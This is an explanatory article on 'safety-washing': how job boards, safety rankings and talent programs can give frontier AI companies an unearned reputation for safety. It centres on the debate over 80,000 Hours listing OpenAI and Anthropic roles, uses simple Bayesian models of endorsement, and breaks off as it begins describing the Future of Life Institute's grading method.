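# Endorsements by safety organizations and the reputation of frontier AI companies: job boards, rankings, talent programs and the risk of safety-washing

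## What safety-washing is and how an endorsement can cause it

Safety-washing is making a company look safer or more careful than its conduct warrants, with or without intent. The word comes from "greenwashing", which means making a firm or product look more environmentally friendly than it is. People use "safety-washing" mostly about frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models.

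Several organizations that work to reduce the risks from AI list frontier AI companies' vacancies, grade the companies on safety, or train people who go on to work there. Each of these choices can act as a curated endorsement, a selection by a trusted body that outsiders can read as approval, even if the body does not intend it. Critics say that such endorsements give the companies a reputation for safety that their conduct does not justify. The organizations reply that they are helping job-seekers, exposing weak practices, or putting careful people where they can do some good.

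Outsiders rely on endorsers because they can see little of a company's safety work themselves. A job applicant can't find out how often a company's safety team has succeeded in delaying a product, and a legislator usually can't either. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) similarly explains greenwashing and "AI washing" by the fact that companies make technical claims that outsiders find hard to verify. AI washing means presenting a product as more intelligent or autonomous than it is, which is a separate problem from safety-washing.

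### From greenwashing to safety-washing

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the word by analogy with two environmental examples. The first is a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Scholl says Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that feature it, but traced the claim to a book hostile to Chevron and warned that it might mislead. The second is the hotel sign that discourages guests from having their towels washed. Scholl guessed that these signs do a little good overall and that some hotels put them up sincerely, but suspected that hotels would care less about waste if utilities cost less.

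The towel sign is a useful example because reusing towels does some good. Washing concerns the gap between what a company does and what people conclude from it, and that gap can be large even when the company has done something real.

Scholl expected the same thing in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. As the field drew more money and attention, more people would gain by presenting their projects as alignment work. The post's one example is a start-up that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl acknowledged knowing the company only from its website. The word "safety-washing" probably predates the post. A commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people working on AI ethics, mostly on Twitter, which may explain why Scholl's search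 for earlier uses turned up little.

A fuller account came six months later, when Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, defined the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case. Vaintrob listed some ways to do it. A company can pick whichever approach to safety is convenient, or use the word "safety" for other things the public wants, such as unbiased output. It can set up a safety team, feature the team in the press and give it little power. Vaintrob also named four harms:

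- People become confused about which problems are important.
- People do damage by accident, for instance by taking a job at a company whose harms they don't know about.
- Everyone feels safer than they should, and prepares less.
- Companies that already enjoy the approval have less reason to do the costly work.

As one remedy, Vaintrob suggested outside validation, modeled on the Certified Humane label for animal products, but warned that companies might game such schemes. One commenter was less hopeful and pointed to the Fair Trade movement, where the involvement of major companies seems to have weakened existing standards and led to more weak certification schemes. In a similar exchange under Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe. Another commenter predicted that researchers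 would treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and that it would push people with nothing to say about safety to talk about it anyway.

A commenter raised an objection with Vaintrob that is harder to answer. Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, the commenter said, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the word "safety-washing" to attack anyone who favours a different approach. Vaintrob called this a good point but doubted that the right answers on climate or animal welfare are as settled as the comment implied. The objection does limit what a critic can fairly test. Evidence can settle whether a company kept a commitment it published or ran the tests it described, but whether its research plan will work is an open question.

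The meaning then shifted from companies to measurements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the word for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety, and tested how easily standard benchmarks allow it. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They arranged these in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and put all the columns on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction, *PC*₁, along which the models differed most. The position of model *i* along that direction, (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ, was its capabilities score, which captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' test scores. Finally, they compared how the models ranked by capabilities score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark.

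Researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, to measure alignment with human preferences. Its correlation with capabilities was 78.7%, higher than the average correlation among the tests of general ability themselves (67.5%). By this measure, an "alignment" benchmark was one more test of ability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher score and announce progress on safety using only accurate figures. The models in the study (Llama 2, Mixtral and others of their time) are long out of date, and so are the percentages, but the method still works for any new benchmark. A low correlation rules out only one way for a benchmark to mislead and, as Ren and colleagues noted, does not make the benchmark good.

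More recent writers have broadened the term further. *Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies it to the systematic overestimation of model safety by current evaluations, which can happen without any company making a claim. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished draft written after the Paris AI Action Summit, applies it to governments, whose summit statement gave safety a single paragraph. The draft plausibly suggests that safety-washing appears when concern about AI safety has become strong enough that powerful actors feel they must pay it lip service, but is still too weak to make them do more.

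### Whether washing requires intent

If safety-washing requires an intent to create a false impression, most of the disputed endorsements do not count, because few people think that a careers adviser or a grader sets out to deceive. The disagreement over whether intent is required has come up repeatedly in arguments over safety research inside frontier AI companies.

Some people want to reserve the term "safety-washing" for deliberate deception, which would mean that no one can do it by accident. They say the term attacks the motives of researchers, many of whom joined the companies because they worried about AI risk. If these researchers' work does little for safety, they argue, the simpler explanation is that the researchers are mistaken, and anyone who alleges more than a mistake should bring more evidence.

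Their opponents reply that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheme either. People whose employer stands to gain billions tend to reason their way to conclusions that suit the employer, and to believe them sincerely. A tobacco company's scientist may be an honest statistician who has rationalized the work. If critics had to prove a plot before raising the possibility of safety-washing, they could almost never raise it.

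The early posts don't settle whether safety-washing requires intent to deceive. Scholl took deception to be the central case but also counted the earnest hoteliers. Vaintrob cited a magazine article on "AI ethics washing" that sorts the people who do it into four groups: the ignorant, those whose good motives have slipped, those who spin, and those who brazenly lie. All four groups engage in washing, though their intent differs by degree. This suggests defining washing by its effect on outsiders and using intent to judge how much someone is to blame.

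Defining safety-washing by its effect suits endorsements better, because readers can come away with too high an opinion of a company even when the endorser selected it sincerely, the company only accepted the endorsement, and nobody lied. However, this definition can cover almost any good publicity unless there is some way to work out what opinion the endorsement warrants.

### Channels and audiences

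Frontier AI companies also describe themselves as safe. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three chatbot developers and concluded that their language builds legitimacy for the companies. It presents them as responsible stewards and spreads responsibility across companies, users and governments, while leaving unclear who answers for failures. But readers know who wrote those documents and can discount them. Journalists routinely do so. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) described the proposed remedies as "relatively toothless". Readers have less reason to discount a selection by an independent safety organization, which makes it worth more to the company.

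Most of the criticism has focused on job boards, rankings and talent programs. Job boards for people who want to do good, especially the one run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, list positions at frontier AI companies despite objections from some of their readers. Rankings and report cards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grade the companies against one another. Talent programs train people in safety research and supply the companies with staff. The companies run some of these programs themselves, such as Anthropic's fellowship, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025.

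*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an early version of the complaint about recruits, there called "align-washing". The complaint is that talented engineers whom the safety community sends to OpenAI and Anthropic help scale up the companies' technology, and that the companies then use their alignment work to market themselves as safety-conscious and avoid stricter safety mandates.

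In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour (2026) makes a related charge against the outside bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. Alfour objects that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research display AI companies as "partners" on their websites, depend on those companies for access to models, and say little in public about the risk of human extinction. In Alfour's experience, people take this lack of public warning as a sign that nothing is urgent. Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the post recommends that funders support it instead of evaluators. Commenters replied that evaluators had helped to get AI laws passed, and that laws are easier to enforce when competent testers already exist. The UK AI Security Institute, which Alfour also criticizes, has said that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Readers who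 infer safety from its involvement anyway are mistaking its decision to test a system for approval.

The harm from a misreading depends on who makes it. A job-seeker may accept an offer, an investor may put in money on better terms, and a customer may buy the product. Vaintrob quoted a survey in which animal-welfare and "natural" claims on packages of meat, dairy and eggs made more than half of consumers more inclined to buy, and American law already treats a false impression of this kind as a harm to customers. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege deception about ChatGPT's safety, whether or not the product is dangerous. Legislators may decide that an industry with careful companies in it can wait for regulation. Journalists pass the impression on to everyone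 else. Endorsements are meant for people who won't look closely at a company themselves. One commenter on Scholl's post thought that safety-washing would rarely fool a smart person who looked closely, and would do its damage among politicians and the general public, who don't.

### A measure of unearned legitimacy

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out what opinion of a company an endorsement justifies. The following numbers are invented.

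Suppose outsiders know only that 30% of companies of a certain kind are careful. Their starting belief that any one of them is careful, the prior, is 0.30. An endorser lists 90% of the careful companies and 60% of the careless ones. Out of 100 companies, it lists 27 of the 30 careful ones and 42 of the 70 careless ones. Since 27 of the 69 listed companies are careful, a listing justifies raising the belief that a company is careful only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.39.

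Suppose readers think the endorser is much stricter than it is and lists only 10% of careless companies. They would expect the list to contain 27 careful companies and 7 careless ones, so the probability they assign to a listed company being careful would rise to 27/34, or 0.79, a gain of 0.49. The endorser's actual selection rule justifies 0.09 of that gain, and the other 0.40 is unearned legitimacy.

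In general, let *p* be the prior, *a* the share of careful companies that the endorser lists, and *b* the share of careless ones. The warranted belief in a listed company is

*W* = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

Readers who put their own guesses in place of *a* and *b* arrive at some other belief, *R*. Unearned legitimacy is *R* − *W*.

The same mistake hurts unlisted companies. Only 3 of the 31 companies actually unlisted are careful, so a reader should give an unlisted company a 0.10 chance of being careful. Readers who believe the list follows the stricter rule think 3 of 66 unlisted companies are careful, so they give it a 0.05 chance.

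| | Listed company | Unlisted company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the selection rule justifies | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Belief that readers hold | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Difference | +0.40 | −0.05 |

These errors don't cancel out. Averaged over all hundred companies, readers now think that 56% are careful, when the true share is still 30%. A legislator deciding whether the industry as a whole needs regulating would badly overestimate how careful it is, even without an opinion on any single company. Readers could in principle catch the mistake by counting the endorsements, because a strict endorser would have listed about 34 companies and this one listed 69. Counting reveals much less when there are only half a dozen companies, as in frontier AI.

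Several endorsements together can mislead even people who understand each of them. Three independent listings under the loose rule would justify a belief of 0.59. If two of the endorsers just copied the third, the three listings would justify only 0.39, the same as a single listing.

The model is crude because it sorts companies into careful and careless, though real companies can be both, depending on the danger, and because it assumes that readers calculate. But it does show that *b* can be high even when the endorser isn't sloppy. A job board may choose vacancies for the good that a person could do in them, and a careless company may well offer useful safety roles (jobs aimed at reducing risks from AI). The board follows its own rule when it lists those jobs, but a reader can mistake the listing for a verdict on the company. Psychologists call this kind of inference, from one favourable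 fact to a company's other qualities, the halo effect.

### When an endorsement does harm, and when it doesn't

An endorsement does this kind of harm only if the endorser's selection tracks companies' conduct poorly. If the endorser listed only 10% of careless companies, a belief of 0.79 would be correct. Readers who assumed an even lower rate of 5% would reach 0.89, which is only 0.09 too high.

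Safety-washing also requires readers to believe that the endorser is more selective than it is. An endorser can list companies almost at random without misleading anyone, as long as everyone knows it. Showing safety-washing therefore takes evidence of what readers believe about a list, as well as evidence that the list includes careless companies.

Finally, the company has to gain something from the belief, such as applicants, sales, cheaper capital or more lenient laws. A flattering opinion does no harm if nobody acts on it. Each of the three conditions is a separate question of fact, and if a particular endorsement fails to meet any one of them, the charge against it fails or is at least much weaker.

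The fourth of Vaintrob's harms is the loss of incentive. Loose selection weakens a careless company's incentive to reform, but overrating by readers strengthens it. In the example, reform raises the company's chance of a listing from 60% to 90%. Readers rate a listed company about 0.75 higher than an unlisted one, so reform brings an expected gain in reputation of 0.22. If the endorser listed only 10% of careless companies, the gain would be 0.60. If the endorser kept the loose rule but readers understood it, the gain would be only 0.09.

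A company can also earn an endorsement, but only if the endorser uses a selection rule that careless companies usually fail and sees enough to apply it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties assess companies' safety and security practices, with deep access to information that the companies do not publish. A recent arrangement at Anthropic goes some way in this direction. According to Neely, six METR staff have access to company hardware, offices and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and a favourable one will mean more because Anthropic cannot veto an unfavourable one. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories set beforehand and decides what falls into them, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR had much less freedom to speak in its earlier work. Its chief executive, quoted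 by Alfour, said that non-disclosure agreements had left it without formal authority to alert anyone to a concern.

An endorser's attention can also lower a company's reputation. Suppose 80% of careless companies and 20% of careful ones fail a safety report card. Of the hundred companies in the example, 62 fail, and only 6 of those are careful, so a failing grade should lower the audience's belief that a company is careful from 0.30 to 0.10. In practice, the effect again depends on the audience, because a company that ranks first in a weak field can advertise its rank and leave out its grade.

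## Job boards that list positions at AI companies

The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs the job board at the centre of this dispute. The charity regards catastrophe from AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, and many of its readers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Employers have already advertised the vacancies elsewhere, so the board's contribution is choosing which ones to list.

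### How a job gets onto the board

Staff at 80,000 Hours regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organizations and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. They list a role if it could help someone make progress on a problem that 80,000 Hours considers pressing, or if it would build "career capital" (skills, connections and credentials that let a person do more good later). As of June 2026, 80,000 Hours says that a reviewer who already knows the organization and the type of role normally spends less than a minute on the details. Reviewers often spend longer on unfamiliar roles and sometimes ask an outside expert for an opinion.

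Frontier AI companies are presumably among the familiar organizations. If so, staff mostly judge them in advance, by deciding which teams and kinds of job at a company are worth listing. They then quickly check each new vacancy against that decision.

Staff also rate roles, but readers see the ratings only through the order of the list. One sorting option gives a role the score

1000(*r* + 1) / *d*¹·⁸,

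where *r* is the staff's rating and *d* is the number of working days since publication. Under this formula, a role with *d* = 4 needs an *r* + 1 about 12 times as large as a role with *d* = 1 to rank level with it. Another option lowers the exponent to 1.1, which cuts the 12 to about 4.6 and gives the ratings more weight. Either way, a reader can't tell a high rating from a recent date.

80,000 Hours says it endorses the roles it lists, not the organizations offering them, and warns that it may not think well of an employer's mission or its other jobs. It asks readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral, because staff miss plenty of good jobs. When readers object that an employer does harm, 80,000 Hours answers that work at a large organization varies widely, so a particular job may do good, teach useful skills or help to improve the organization from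 within, even if the organization as a whole seems harmful. It adds that such an employee might absorb the employer's values or "unintentionally signal support for harmful work", but it does not raise the possibility that its own listings could also signal support.

Someone who only opens the board sees much less than this. For at least a year during the dispute, the line at the top read "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career." Each vacancy has a card that names and briefly describes the employer. 80,000 Hours uses language models to summarize the job advertisement in bullet points, so most of what the card conveys about the work comes from the employer. When Remmelt, a critic of the board, described the site in 2024, a button on the card led straight to the employer's own page, so a reader could reach a company's application form without seeing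 the FAQ or any article about the risks of the work.

### Objections to non-safety roles

In May 2023 Remmelt emailed 80,000 Hours about jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that its job board listed under AI safety, and later published the email in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. The OpenAI jobs included an IT support role looking after Mac computers and audio-visual equipment, and a software engineering role building and deploying AI products. The Anthropic jobs included a technical product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian", who would document good practice for customers' tasks. Remmelt suspected that more than half of the board's readers knew little about the companies' record, and thought the board's company cards made matters worse. Anthropic's card repeated the company's description of itself as a safety and research company.

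80,000 Hours took down one job, for a software engineer on a team handling human data, because it now looked more focused on capabilities than the posting that had originally entered its system. This is awkward for a board that checks quickly, since an advertisement can evidently differ from the one that staff approved.

Remmelt went public with the complaint in February 2024. Staff replied that since June 2023 they had been linking the cards to an article on the pros and cons of working at AI companies. The links had accidentally disappeared a few weeks earlier, and nobody had noticed until Remmelt complained. Staff restored them and removed the prompt engineer role because it fell below their bar, but they still defended listing non-safety jobs at AI companies. Benjamin Hilton, the article's author, said that working at one of these companies could be the best step for some readers "even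 in non-safety roles", and called this the core reason for listing them.

In early 2024, 80,000 Hours was recommending some product jobs at Anthropic, so a reader might have thought well of such jobs without any halo effect. Remmelt disagreed with 80,000 Hours about whether it was right to recommend them.

### The call to remove OpenAI

Two events in the spring of 2024 changed the argument. Several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned. The team worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power but reportedly did not deliver it, and dissolved the team after the resignations. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticize the company or disclose the agreements.

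In July, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI should lose its place because of these events. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought it would take unusual skill and a lot of inside knowledge, neither of which a public job board selects for. In Raemon's view, OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt and now had to show that careful people could achieve something by joining. Raemon also wanted Anthropic removed, but considered that case less clear.

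Conor Barnes, who runs the board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and had lost confidence that it would put safety first, but said that the board did not endorse organizations. Since the news broke, the board had narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of OpenAI's advertised jobs. Barnes argued that the security jobs would be worth doing even at a company known to be reckless, because the world is better off if its models don't leak. Raemon thought this argument was at least reasonable, and most of the later debate was about the alignment jobs.

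Barnes also rewrote the note about OpenAI on the cards, twice in five weeks.

| Date | How the card described OpenAI | Advice to applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | A research and deployment company with roles in alignment and safety | None |
| Before 5 July 2024 | A "leading" company with teams on alignment, policy and security | A link to "considerations" about such work, and a mention of news stories about OpenAI's safety work |
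| 5 July 2024 | The same | 80,000 Hours "recommends" specific positions and does not necessarily recommend others |
| 8 August 2024 | A "frontier" company with the same teams | 80,000 Hours "posts" specific positions; a link to "concerns about doing harm"; a mention of concerns about HR practices |

The revisions moved steadily away from praise. Even the last one mentioned neither the resignations nor the broken promise about computing power, which were Raemon's main reasons for distrust. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, welcomed the new text but questioned the article it linked to about the HR concerns, which dealt with clauses that kept staff from talking to regulators. If Nanda were warning a friend about OpenAI, he would first mention that the company had been willing to threaten millions of dollars of stock that people had already earned.

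For more detail, readers had to follow the link to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Koehler (2024), under the same title, introduced a revised version in August 2024 and explained that the past year's events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about such work. The article's verdict is "it's complicated". It favours jobs in alignment research, security and the writing of safety policies, but says the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems, including sales, communications, HR, operations and research on more powerful models. It advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust a company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. It also recounts the superalignment affair, warns that current staff will give a biased picture, and tells people to be ready to quit.

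The article is more candid than anything on the cards, but it is long, and job seekers can get to the application form much faster without reading it. Its comparison of the companies dates mostly from the summer of 2024.

### The board's policy since then

The changes did not settle when a company would be removed from the job board altogether. In October 2024, *What should OpenAI do that it hasn't already done*, a short post on LessWrong, asked what would make 80,000 Hours stop implicitly endorsing OpenAI. The writer called the question sarcastic yet genuine and could not find the answer in either forum's discussion.

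Barnes later told another critic that the board's policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies, and asked the critic to point out any listing that looked like safety work in name only. The critic had complained of dozens of jobs in capabilities, lobbying and "propaganda", but named none in reply. Instead, the critic argued that nobody can reliably align a superintelligent system, so all safety research at companies trying to build one is safety-washing. The board could meet that objection only by listing no jobs at these companies.

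The policy is much stricter than the one Hilton defended. How strict it is depends on what staff count as "capabilities" work, since an IT or policy job may not count. Remmelt counted 33 Anthropic jobs on the board in July 2024, after the number of OpenAI listings had fallen.

In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board stopped posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and kept only junior ones. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* attributes the change to the speed of AI progress that year, which had convinced Barnes that experienced people would do far more good working on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world dramatically. Barnes accepted that the change might shrink the audience but did not expect engagement to fall much, because most users were already looking for AI jobs. Since an earlier shift towards AI in 2025,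 about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 4% on a balanced mix, and 8% only or mostly on other roles.

The 88% figure shows that most of the board's users look for the kind of work where frontier AI companies are major employers. It does not show how many want to work at one, because the category also includes jobs at government institutes, think tanks and research nonprofits.

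Barnes changed "recommend" to "post" on the OpenAI card in 2024, but in the announcement described the removal of senior health and animal roles as having "stopped recommending" them. According to the announcement, the board's minimum standard gives the audience clarity about "what we think the best options are". Readers could reasonably take a listing on this board as a recommendation. The absence of a senior global health job is no longer neutral either, because 80,000 Hours decided against the whole category.

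### Whether a listing changes who gets hired

Most of the arguments about a particular listing concern the terms of one sum. Let *q* be the chance that the listing changes who gets the job. Let *v* be the good that the new person would do in it, and *u* the good that the other candidate would have done. Finally, let *c* be the harm done when readers take the listing as approval of the company. The listing does more good than harm if

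*q*(*v* − *u*) > *c*.

A commenter called JackM argued that *v* is greater than *u* because, if the board drops OpenAI, OpenAI will still fill the job, probably with someone who cares less about safety. This is a form of the replaceability argument, that what matters about taking a job is the difference between you and whoever would have taken it otherwise.

80,000 Hours itself criticizes a related argument, that harmful work is excusable because someone else would do it anyway. It responds in its review that a company offers you the job because it expects you to do it better than the next candidate, which makes taking the job worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra candidate increases the amount of work done. This reasoning applies to useful work as well. If OpenAI can't easily find another good alignment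 researcher, then *u* is small, and a listing that brings one in adds nearly all of *v*. The response therefore strengthens the case for listing jobs, as long as the jobs are good.

Raemon thought OpenAI was good at hiring competent people and steering them into harmful work. A typical recruit would therefore do slight harm on net, though close to none given that someone else would otherwise have taken the job. Raemon guessed that only around the top half a percent of effective altruists had the independence of mind to be worth considering for such a job, and that those people did not find work through job boards. JackM thought the necessary skills were common among effective altruists, but neither had any data.

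Barnes has said that the board would not use the replaceability argument to justify listing a job it considered harmful, in the hope that its readers would do less harm than other applicants, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". The board might list a job in which the average recruit would do harm but one of its readers would do good, though Barnes could not think of an example.

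Another commenter, Elizabeth, disputed *q*. Elizabeth argued that OpenAI is so famous that learning of its safety jobs only through 80,000 Hours is a sign that someone won't contribute much to safety. In Elizabeth's view, the listing would mostly affect people who already knew of the company and were unsure about applying, and the halo effect of the 80,000 Hours name would persuade them. Elizabeth made an exception for security specialists, who might never have thought of applying to OpenAI. Jeff Kaufman, who had been defending the board on other points, accepted Elizabeth's argument as a fair reason to drop the safety jobs.

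The argument is good but proves slightly less than Elizabeth wanted. Someone can know that OpenAI exists without knowing that it has an opening this week on a particular team. In an earlier discussion of the board, one user said that a single list saved having to sign up for alerts from every employer, and that benefit applies to famous employers too. So *q* is probably above zero for safety researchers, though 80,000 Hours has not published how many people get jobs through each listing.

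A LessWrong commenter used a similar premise to defend the board, saying that few people with a decent chance of a safety job at OpenAI could be unaware of what had happened there. If so, these candidates don't need a warning, but they hardly need the listing either, which leaves mainly its effect on everyone else. The listing is beneficial only when it leads to a hire, but *c* can grow with every reader who sees the card, including the great majority who will never apply.

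Ben Millwood doubted that OpenAI would notice a delisting or that anyone senior there would worry about it, so he thought the job board should do whatever had the best direct consequences. Raemon agreed that the community had no bargaining power and said that the aim was to protect its own beliefs about which companies were safe.

This concession weakens part of Raemon's case, the complaint that the listing gives OpenAI "free marketing and resources". If OpenAI would hardly miss the listing, the listing can't help the company much. Both claims can be true only if the board sends OpenAI few people by the company's standards but many by the standards of AI safety. That is quite plausible, since the field is small and Raemon thought the board was its largest channel of recruits from effective altruism. The main harm of a bad listing would then be that the field loses researchers and judgement.

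### Taking the company's word for the job

All of this depends on whether a job labelled "alignment" actually involves alignment work. Raemon asked Barnes how the board would notice if OpenAI started labelling ordinary work as alignment. The example was an opening for an alignment researcher whose advertised duties included writing efficient training code and running machine-learning experiments. Raemon gave a 60% chance that this was closer to a capabilities role with some lip service to alignment.

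Barnes replied that the board already left out some of OpenAI's safety-sounding jobs because it lacked confidence in them, and that it increasingly judged jobs by team. Barnes was happy to send people to the Alignment Science team, which worked on making AI systems follow human intent, and to the Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, but was more cautious about the Safety Systems team, because its safety work could blend into product work. These judgements assumed, Barnes said, that the team descriptions were not "straightforward lies". Barnes would count it against a team if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its goal to put less emphasis on safety.

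To Barnes's credit, an outsider can check both tests. But OpenAI's superalignment team would have passed them. Until OpenAI dissolved the team, it published research and had a stated goal that was clearly focused on safety. Its members complained that they lacked computing power and support, which neither test measures. The tests can identify a team that does no safety research, but they can't show whether a company ignores its safety team or gives it too few resources.

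Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* disagreed about how often "safety" labels on jobs mislead. One was about 55% confident that a "safety" role at OpenAI had much to do with preventing an existential catastrophe, and perhaps 25% confident that it did more good than harm by that standard. Another thought the chance was close to zero that OpenAI had any role in which every qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities. A defender of the jobs would have been shocked if OpenAI had forced people hired for a safety role into capabilities research, and pointed to its recent papers on interpreting models and on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, which were plainly attempts at safety research. Another commenter had heard of safety staff being under heavy pressure to make their work useful for products.

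These people were partly answering different questions. As the defender pointed out, a job can consist of genuine safety research even if the company never adopts the results. The published papers are good evidence that such jobs existed in 2024, but they are no evidence about whether the company was careful. An outsider might infer that it was from seeing the jobs on a trusted board.

### The board as a rating agency

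Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the arrangement was too polite. Habryka said that effective altruists, and 80,000 Hours in particular, were "playing the role of a rating agency", and that an agency that can't give a bad rating fails at its main job. Habryka drafted a card that compared working at OpenAI to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does, and advised against any job there outside safety and security. Owen Cotton-Barratt largely agreed with the comparison to a rating agency but wanted a gentler tone. He argued that if the board told people to treat an employer as hostile, the employer might treat the board's readers as hostile too, and they would have to hide how they had found the job. Habryka thought the board should give its honest opinion and accept any retaliation.

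The board's rules make Habryka's point harder to answer. Under its FAQ, a listing is a positive signal and an absence is neutral, so the board cannot express a negative opinion by leaving a company out. Even if it had removed OpenAI, as Raemon asked, readers who trusted the FAQ should have concluded nothing from the absence. The board would have needed an announcement or a bluntly worded card to tell them it disapproved.

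Barnes wrote that, after reading news about Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, "I decided to take down Manifund's opportunities, but did not announce it." This is hard to reconcile with the board's principle of judging roles and not organizations, because Barnes removed all of Manifund's roles based on a view of the organization.

Habryka supported the comparison with the precedent of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, and Habryka said that many people had taken the movement's word about him seriously and that this had caused enormous harm. 80,000 Hours had interviewed Bankman-Fried, and one commenter cited the interview as a reason to distrust its judgement. Remmelt's email quoted an earlier passage in which Habryka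 also compared Anthropic to FTX, claiming to be only marginally better at judging the moral character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's.

The FTX case is a fair warning that a community can endorse someone it has not checked, but it differs from the job board in two important ways. First, FTX concealed its fraud, so people who praised Bankman-Fried could say they had been deceived. OpenAI's exit agreements and the superalignment resignations were public by July 2024, and the complaint was that the board's operators knew about them and told readers too little. Second, the movement had held up Bankman-Fried himself as someone to admire, whereas the board listed a handful of selected jobs and readers were told not to assume that its operators approved of the rest. Habryka gave no estimate of how many people had relied on the movement's praise of FTX, so the case can't be used to judge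 how heavily people rely on a job listing.

Raemon also wanted other organizations to drop OpenAI, including from the job fair at EA Global, a series of effective altruism conferences. Job-seekers who would rather avoid frontier AI companies can use a board with a different scope. 80,000 Hours recommends the EA Opportunity Board, which focuses more on effective altruist organizations. It also recommends Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare and Probably Good for a broad range of causes. But it presents these boards as places to find other kinds of work, and their scope doesn't imply a judgment of the AI companies.

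### What readers conclude from a listing

Barnes would list security jobs even at a company that was certainly reckless. In the earlier model, the board would then be as likely to list a careless company as a careful one with the same vacancies (*a* = *b*), and the formula for the warranted belief reduces to *W* = *p*. A reader who sees such a job should not think any better of the company, and any improvement in opinion is unearned legitimacy. Listings for direct safety jobs should improve a reader's opinion only to the extent that careful companies create more of these jobs that pass the board's checks.

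Readers have some excuse for taking a listing as approval of the employer, because the board mixes these companies with employers that 80,000 Hours admires. Suppose it thinks well of 95 out of 100 listed organizations and lists the other five only for particular jobs. Someone who takes every listing as approval will be right 95 times and have little reason to drop the habit, but all five mistakes will concern the employers that most need a second look. A commenter called calebp said that it was reasonable to extend a recommendation from one role to the rest of the organization for most employers on the board, but not for OpenAI.

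Nobody has published a measurement of how many readers take a listing as approval of the organization. Cotton-Barratt, who suggested splitting the board to separate roles at employers 80,000 Hours fully supports from the rest, was fairly sure that many do. He said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than about 10% of the board's visitors thought 80,000 Hours was "kind of endorsing" the organizations.

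The nearest thing to evidence is a Twitter poll that another critic ran in 2023 or earlier. The critic asked whether people knew that the board mixed jobs with a direct impact with jobs meant mainly to build career capital, and whether this mattered. Of the 140 voters, 55% said they had not known and thought it important. 80,000 Hours then made changes that largely satisfied the critic, and it now tags some of the jobs as "Career development". The voters chose to take part, and the poll was about jobs rather than employers, but the result suggests that many people who follow effective altruism had misread the board on a point that its FAQ explained.

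## Rankings and report cards on AI company safety

Unlike a job listing under the 80,000 Hours rules, a report card can give a company a bad mark. The best-known report card on frontier AI companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long called for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. Twice a year, it asks outside experts to grade the leading companies. Seven experts graded nine companies for the latest edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Anthropic came first, no company got more than a C+, and three failed.

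People may well think better of Anthropic if they hear only that it came first, and may think worse of it if they hear only about the C+. Whether the index works as an endorsement depends on how the institute grades companies and which part of the result people hear about.

### How the institute grades companies

The institute picks companies mainly for the capability of their models, using a public leaderboard called Arena, and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Being in the index is therefore no compliment to a company's safety. Staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

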